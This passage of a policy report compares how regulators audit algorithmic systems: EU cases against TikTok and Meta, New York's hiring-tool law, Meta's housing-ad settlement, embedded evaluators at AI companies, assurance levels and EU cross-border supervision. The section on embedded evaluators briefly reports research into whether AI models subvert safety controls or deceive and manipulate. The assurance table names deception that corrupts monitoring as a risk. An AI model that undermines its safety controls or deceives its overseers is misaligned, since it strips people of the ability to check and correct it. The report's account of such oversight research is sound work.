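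TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and respond before any final decision. Outsiders cannot yet judge the evidence well, because the Commission keeps its test methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them. For example, it has not said publicly how it selected the 20,000 videos. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

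The Commission wants TikTok to rely on users' stated preferences instead of how long they watch a video. That would change how the feed works for everyone. No first-round audit recommendation on systemic risk was nearly as far-reaching. Most were for clearer policies or better documentation.

### The Commission's case against Meta

The Commission announced similar findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram on 3 December 2026. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these advertisements had generated billions of views in the EU. Many used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment.

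The Commission believes Meta did not properly assess how likely and severe this risk was. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly assessments. The Commission also criticises Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in large numbers, and for giving users inadequate tools to report them.

Its evidence included public sources, Meta's replies to requests for information, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. Its press release does not explain how it counted the advertisements, or mention tests comparable to those on TikTok. For this risk, the records may be more useful than an experiment, because whether an advertisement is a scam does not depend on who sees it, unlike a rabbit hole, which exists only in the sequence of videos one person receives.

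Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). These figures show considerable effort, but not how many scams remained online or how long each ran before Meta removed it. A regulator could estimate that from a random sample of the advertisements shown on a given day.

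These findings are also preliminary. Meta can inspect the file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the board of national regulators before it decides. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion, the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific than the DSA. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if the tools have had an independent audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in advance. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, or have a direct financial interest in the firm that did.

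The city prescribes the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out each group's impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the ratio for women is 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor has to calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

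Two auditors with the same data should therefore get nearly the same numbers, which was not true of the DSA audits. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, although it may be sued under ordinary discrimination law.

The choice of data can also make the results misleading. A software company's customers can pool their records for a joint audit. Suppose ten employers of equal size do this. Nine select half of the men and half of the women, while the tenth selects half of the men but only 20% of the women. The pooled selection rate for women is 47%, so the published ratio is 0.94, while the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.40. Auditors may also leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The ratios exclude candidates who did not state their sex or race, though the summary must give their number. *Auditing the Audits*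 (Gerchick, Metaxa and colleagues, 2025) examines the audits published under the law.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, where the students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Each employer decides whether its tool does so, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law. This ambiguity gives the paper its title. Employers can also choose not to publish a bad ratio, so the published ratios may be better than typical ones.

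The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work in December 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had received only two complaints, unsurprisingly, since rejected candidates rarely know that software played a part. Fines start at $500 and rise to at most $1,500 for each later violation.

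### The settlement over Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022, the US Department of Justice sued Meta for discrimination in housing advertisements and settled the case at the same time. The department alleged, among other things, that Meta's delivery algorithm used sex and race in selecting which eligible users would see an advertisement, even if the advertiser had not asked for this. Meta paid a civil penalty of about $115,000, the legal maximum, and agreed to change the system.

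The agreed measure, called variance, compares the people an advertiser allowed to see an advertisement with those who saw it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 35% of the views, the variance for sex is 15 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity.

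To meet these targets, Meta built the Variance Reduction System. While an ad is running, the system repeatedly measures the overall make-up of the ad's audience and adjusts the bids that determine who sees the ad next. Meta estimates the racial make-up of an audience from surnames and locations, much as LinkedIn does. It also adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

The consultancy Guidehouse, as independent reviewer, regularly checked Meta's figures against the targets and found that Meta was meeting them. The figures covered advertisements that real users had seen. Court oversight of Meta under the settlement ended on 27 June 2026.

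Meeting the targets did not necessarily give more people access to housing advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Korolova and colleagues, 2025) points out that the settlement's measure counts views instead of people, so ten views by one woman count as much as one view each by ten women. Meta could also reduce the variance by showing an advertisement to men less often. If half of the eligible users are women and an advertisement receives 600 views from men and 400 from women, cutting the men's views to 400 would bring the variance from 10 points to zero without increasing women's views.

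The 10% limit is also fairly generous. The advertisement with 600 and 400 views would meet it, although women received only two thirds as many views as men.

Imana's team then tested the system from outside by buying advertisements with an ordinary advertiser's access. The system reduced variance, but it raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The team noticed this side effect because it was asking a different question from Guidehouse, whose task was to verify agreed numbers. The team also tested an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

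### How the four approaches compare

| | Measurable duty | Independence | Behaviour tested | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA audits | Rarely for systemic risks; platforms supply many definitions | Platform chooses, pays and can replace the auditor | Little, according to the public reports | Published reply to recommendations; the Commission may act |
| Commission investigations | No fixed limit; the Commission decides what is adequate | Public authority | Extensively for TikTok; for Meta, mainly documents, complaints and other records | Fine of up to 6% of revenue after a final decision |
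| Local Law 144 | Prescribed ratio without a minimum | Auditor may have no direct financial interest | Past decisions or test data | Small fines, weak enforcement |
| Meta housing settlement | Numerical targets | Outside reviewer under court oversight | Delivery of live advertisements | Court enforcement until June 2026 |

The settlement is the only one of the four with a clear numerical target, a test of the live system and a court to enforce the result. It is also the narrowest, covering one type of advertisement at one company. A numerical target is harder to set for rabbit holes, because nobody has established how many sad videos in a row are too many. The Commission could still require TikTok to choose a limit, publish it and report how often users exceed it.

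New York's experience suggests that requiring a precise calculation achieves little if firms can decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The lender's regulator could avoid this problem by keeping its own register of lenders that use automated scoring. It could also learn from the housing settlement and set a minimum approval rate for the worse-treated group as well as a limit on the parity gap. If it limited only the gap, the lender could comply by refusing more people from the other group.

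## How regulators can organise oversight

The lender's regulator could audit the scoring model with its own staff, let the lender hire an auditor, assign an accredited outside firm, or place evaluators at the lender. It also has to decide how much certainty to ask for, which authority handles which part of the system, and which lenders to examine.

### Who should audit

A regulator's own staff are in the strongest legal position. They can demand records, and the lender can neither replace them nor withhold their fee. But regulators often lack staff who know the technology. Raji and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to manufacturers' own benchmarks for medical devices that use AI.

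If the lender hires the auditor, the public pays nothing and the regulator gets many audits without recruiting anyone. But the lender can choose a lenient auditor or replace a strict one.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the rules for a random selection of plants. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to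 falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several rules at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the payment. Auditors can also repeat a chimney reading more easily than a judgement about "systemic risk". A parity gap is more like a chimney reading, because a second auditor can send the same applications to the same version of the model.

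A regulator could copy the Gujarat rules by accrediting auditors, assigning them to lenders and paying them from a common fund. The European Commission already collects money in a similar way under the Digital Services Act, by charging very large platforms a supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. Brundage and colleagues also propose safeguards including disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. But accreditation takes time to set up and can shut out the journalists and small research groups who have found many of the known problems.

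### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues for embedded evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which mostly involved an unreleased research model. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

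Anthropic and OpenAI both promised employee-level access in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started work under these terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | An agreed scope for each assessor, in a secure on-site environment |
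| Size | Six people | Six people for four months (Apollo); six weeks (Transluce) |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Power to redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |
| Right to discuss limits | METR may describe the redactions and say whether it finds them justified | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

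OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls, from training to use inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an assessment limited to the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears to offer much more restricted access than the "employee level" access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this.

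A company's power to redact an audit report can matter more than the access it gives auditors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a broader power than it had described in October, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and list what had been removed, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

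METR has also used its access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Some evaluators are paid by the company they evaluate, and others are not. METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, though it used free computing on Anthropic's models. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture for its work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not yet exist.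 Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators who depend financially on the company they evaluate, and it is hard to see how Accenture meets them.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR discloses. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers, METR acknowledges that its reliance on good relations with the companies shaped the process, for example by letting them drop out without a public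 announcement.

The objection about authority is the most serious, but legislators could address it. They could forbid companies to end an evaluator's access without the regulator's consent, limit redactions to listed categories, and require companies to send the regulator the unredacted report. Embedding is probably unnecessary for the lender, because a regulator can learn most of what it needs from logs, files and test applications. Embedding suits companies whose main risks arise before a model reaches customers.

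### How much assurance to demand

Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance so that readers know how far to rely on an opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the developers of the most capable models. The AALs describe how much confidence an audit as a whole can justify, unlike Charnock and Casper's AL1 to AL3, which are levels of access.

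| Level | Duration | What auditors do | What they can still miss | Forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions with safety filters on and off; read selected documents; interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Use grey-box access; repeat some of the company's tests; interview staff in several departments; check that the tested model is the one in use | Problems in parts they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
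| AAL-3, high | Several years | Use white-box access to all models; examine any system or decision; follow computing use and major decisions as they happen | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Work in several independent teams; inspect sites without warning; verify hardware and tamper-evident logs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

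The last two forecasts assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in some ways, in that it took months and drew on interviews and internal records. But it focused on the pace of research and did not audit the company's safety measures as a whole. AAL-2 now looks achievable when a company cooperates, but AAL-3 requires powers that no evaluator in the table of embedded arrangements has.

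The higher levels are meant to prevent what the proposal calls abstraction errors, in which an audit draws a wrong conclusion about the company from accurate findings about one part of it. An auditor might test the flagship product and overlook a riskier internal model. At the lender, the equivalent would be testing the German branch thoroughly and missing a trial version in Portugal. An auditor might also correctly find that the public service is secure but miss that the servers holding the model's weights are poorly protected.

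Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. If these figures applied to the lender, which handles a million applications a year, AAL-1 would cost 30 to 60 cents per application and AAL-2 at least a dollar. That would be affordable for most loans. A small lender with 10,000 applications a year would pay at least $100 per application at AAL-2, so a regulator could reserve that level for large lenders or for those that fail a simpler test.

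The levels are based on expert judgement, and Brundage and colleagues give no error rates for them. A regulator could measure error rates by planting faults in a test model and counting how many an accredited auditor finds, as researchers have done with AI agents.

### Systems that cross borders

Suppose the lender is a bank and some of the 20 countries where it operates are in the EU. The EU's AI Act treats most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The lender rents a payslip reader built on a general-purpose language model and runs its software on another company's cloud servers. Different authorities are then responsible for different parts of one lending decision.

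| Part of the system | Authority | Main powers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | National financial supervisor | Full access to documentation and to training, validation and test data; source code if other checks prove insufficient | Duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 |
| General-purpose model behind the payslip reader | European Commission, through its AI Office | Demand documents; test the model; ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it; impose fines | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
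| Cloud host, if the EU designates it as critical | One of the three EU financial supervisory authorities, as lead overseer | Demand information; inspect premises; issue recommendations | Regulation applies since 17 January 2025 |

The national supervisor can inspect the scoring model's source code only after showing that it needs the code to assess compliance, and that tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. This protects trade secrets without hindering the supervisor much, because it can learn less about a learned model from the source code than from the model's data and behaviour.

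The Commission can first demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If these do not settle whether a developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

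Under the Act, if the national supervisor cannot finish investigating the lender because the language model's developer withholds information, it can turn to the AI Office. The Office can enforce access and must pass on the relevant information within 30 days. If one national authority restricts a dangerous system, it must notify the others. If neither they nor the Commission object within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must also take appropriate measures, so a restriction on the lender's system in France would lead to measures in Spain too.

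Cloud hosts come under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which protects the EU's financial sector from technology failures. Without it, hundreds of supervisors might each try to inspect the same few suppliers. DORA's joint oversight works as follows:

1. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets identify suppliers whose failure would endanger the financial system. In November 2025 they designated 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.
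2. One authority becomes lead overseer for each supplier.
3. A joint team examines the supplier. It includes staff from the EU authorities and from national supervisors whose banks use the service.
4. The lead overseer issues recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not.
5. If the supplier does not deal with the risks, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

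A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. Suppliers also pay for the oversight but do not choose who carries it out.

DORA is a good model for overseeing shared AI suppliers, with two limits. First, its recommendations do not bind the supplier directly, and a bank that depends on one cloud company may be unable to leave it quickly, so the last resort of ordering the bank to leave may not be a credible threat. Second, DORA concerns outages and security, so a joint team would have no reason to check whether the payslip reader treats older applicants fairly. An equivalent for AI would need a wider remit and a way to designate model developers that many firms depend on.

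American states have passed separate laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

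One strict state can be enough to bring about an audit, because each developer offers largely the same models everywhere. But with three sets of rules, a developer may also have to work with three definitions of an incident and report the same event three times. None of these laws would cover the lender, because it does not develop frontier models.

### Staff, computing power and the choice of targets

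Regulators need staff to use their legal powers. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2022, would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts, as Raji and colleagues report. Congress did not pass it. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take six people four months, or two person-years. At that rate, 75 people working full-time on such assessments could complete about 37 a year.

Auditors also need computing power, and they often use the auditee's, as METR did at Anthropic and OpenAI. This saves money, but it can let the company watch the tests and learn what the auditor is looking for. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend secure environments that the auditee cannot observe or influence. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that provides this, though so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

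Regulators can share much of the technical work. The UK institute publishes Inspect, a free program for running tests on language models, and the AI Act provides for EU testing centres that advise national authorities. Shared tools save the most effort on tasks that hardly vary between countries, such as calculating margins of error or checking whether a model has changed. But a mistake in a shared tool can affect every regulator that uses it, and firms can prepare for a test that every regulator runs.

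No regulator can examine every system in depth. Raji and colleagues found that inspectors with limited capacity in other fields tend to respond to complaints or use a rough measure of risk. Complaints are a poor guide to automated decisions, as New York's hiring law showed. Risk measures are better, but they only detect the kinds of problem that someone has thought of. Adding some random audits helps find other kinds and keeps apparently safe firms alert.

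Suppose a regulator supervises 200 lenders and can audit ten a year, seven chosen by risk and three at random from the other 193. Each of those 193 has a 1.6% chance of an audit a year. If a lender saves €1 million a year by breaking the rules, and an audit would always reveal this, the fine must exceed about €64 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. Few regulators could impose such a fine on a small lender.

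An inexpensive first test of all 200 lenders would change this calculation. The regulator could require each lender to run a file of 9,604 suitable applications and report the decisions, then choose its full audits from the lenders with the largest gaps. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten fair lenders would look suspicious by chance, which is as many as the regulator can audit, so it would need a stricter threshold or a second file for the lenders it flags. Lenders could also falsify their answers, so the regulator would have to check some of the reported decisions against real ones.

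### The objection that audits legitimise what they examine

Some critics doubt that more audits would help. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu warn that weak audits can give companies cover for harmful practices, as "greenwashing" does for polluters. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, argues in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that technical audits can entrench that power by directing attention to flaws a company can measure and repair, and away from whether it should use the system at all. An audit might show that the lender's model treats men and women alike without anyone asking whether the lender should score people on 200 details of their lives.

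Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, are more concerned about who will carry out the audits. They expect traditional auditing firms to shape how audits are done under EU and British platform law. Standard procedures may then replace ambitious research methods, or subcontracting and tight deadlines may undermine them. The first audits under the Digital Services Act partly support these concerns.

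Audits do sometimes change conduct. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution when audits became more honest. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) re-tested facial analysis products from the three companies that the *Gender Shades* project had publicly named for misclassifying the sex of darker-skinned women. Within seven months, all three had released new versions, and their error rates for these women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, and better accuracy does not answer AI Now's question of whether anyone should use such a product. Still, both cases suggest that audits change conduct when the auditor is independent of the company being audited and someone else can act on the result.

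Raji and colleagues accept much of the criticism and conclude that audits alone are unlikely to produce accountability. They compare AI audits with corporate reports on social and environmental responsibility, where vague standards have let companies get approval easily. They propose designing the whole system that surrounds an audit, including how auditors are chosen and paid, what they may see, which standards they apply and what has to happen afterwards.

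Public standards would stop companies from writing their own criteria. Nearly all the audit systems Raji and colleagues surveyed in other industries have specific standards. Auditors of organic food, for example, use a federal standard. A detailed standard can become a checklist, so it should specify the result to measure, such as the parity gap in live decisions, and let auditors add their own tests.

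Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would make careless work riskier for auditors, but it would not solve market concentration, because multi-year audits at AAL-3 need large teams, which favours large firms. A small specialist could take part as a subcontractor, an arrangement that Terzis and colleagues distrust. A regulator could reduce that risk by letting subcontractors publish their own findings.

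Outside access matters because uninvited researchers can ask questions that neither the company nor its auditor has considered. Raji and colleagues criticise laws that give only academics access to data, since journalists and civil society groups have also uncovered serious failures. Legal protection for careful, good-faith testing would help these groups and cost a regulator much less than an audit.

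The last requirement is an enforceable remedy. If the lender exceeded the permitted gap, the regulator could give it three months to correct the model, send a different auditor to repeat the test on live decisions, and order the lender to reconsider the applications it had wrongly refused. If the lender withheld records without a good reason, the auditor could draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, and report that the lender had failed to show compliance.
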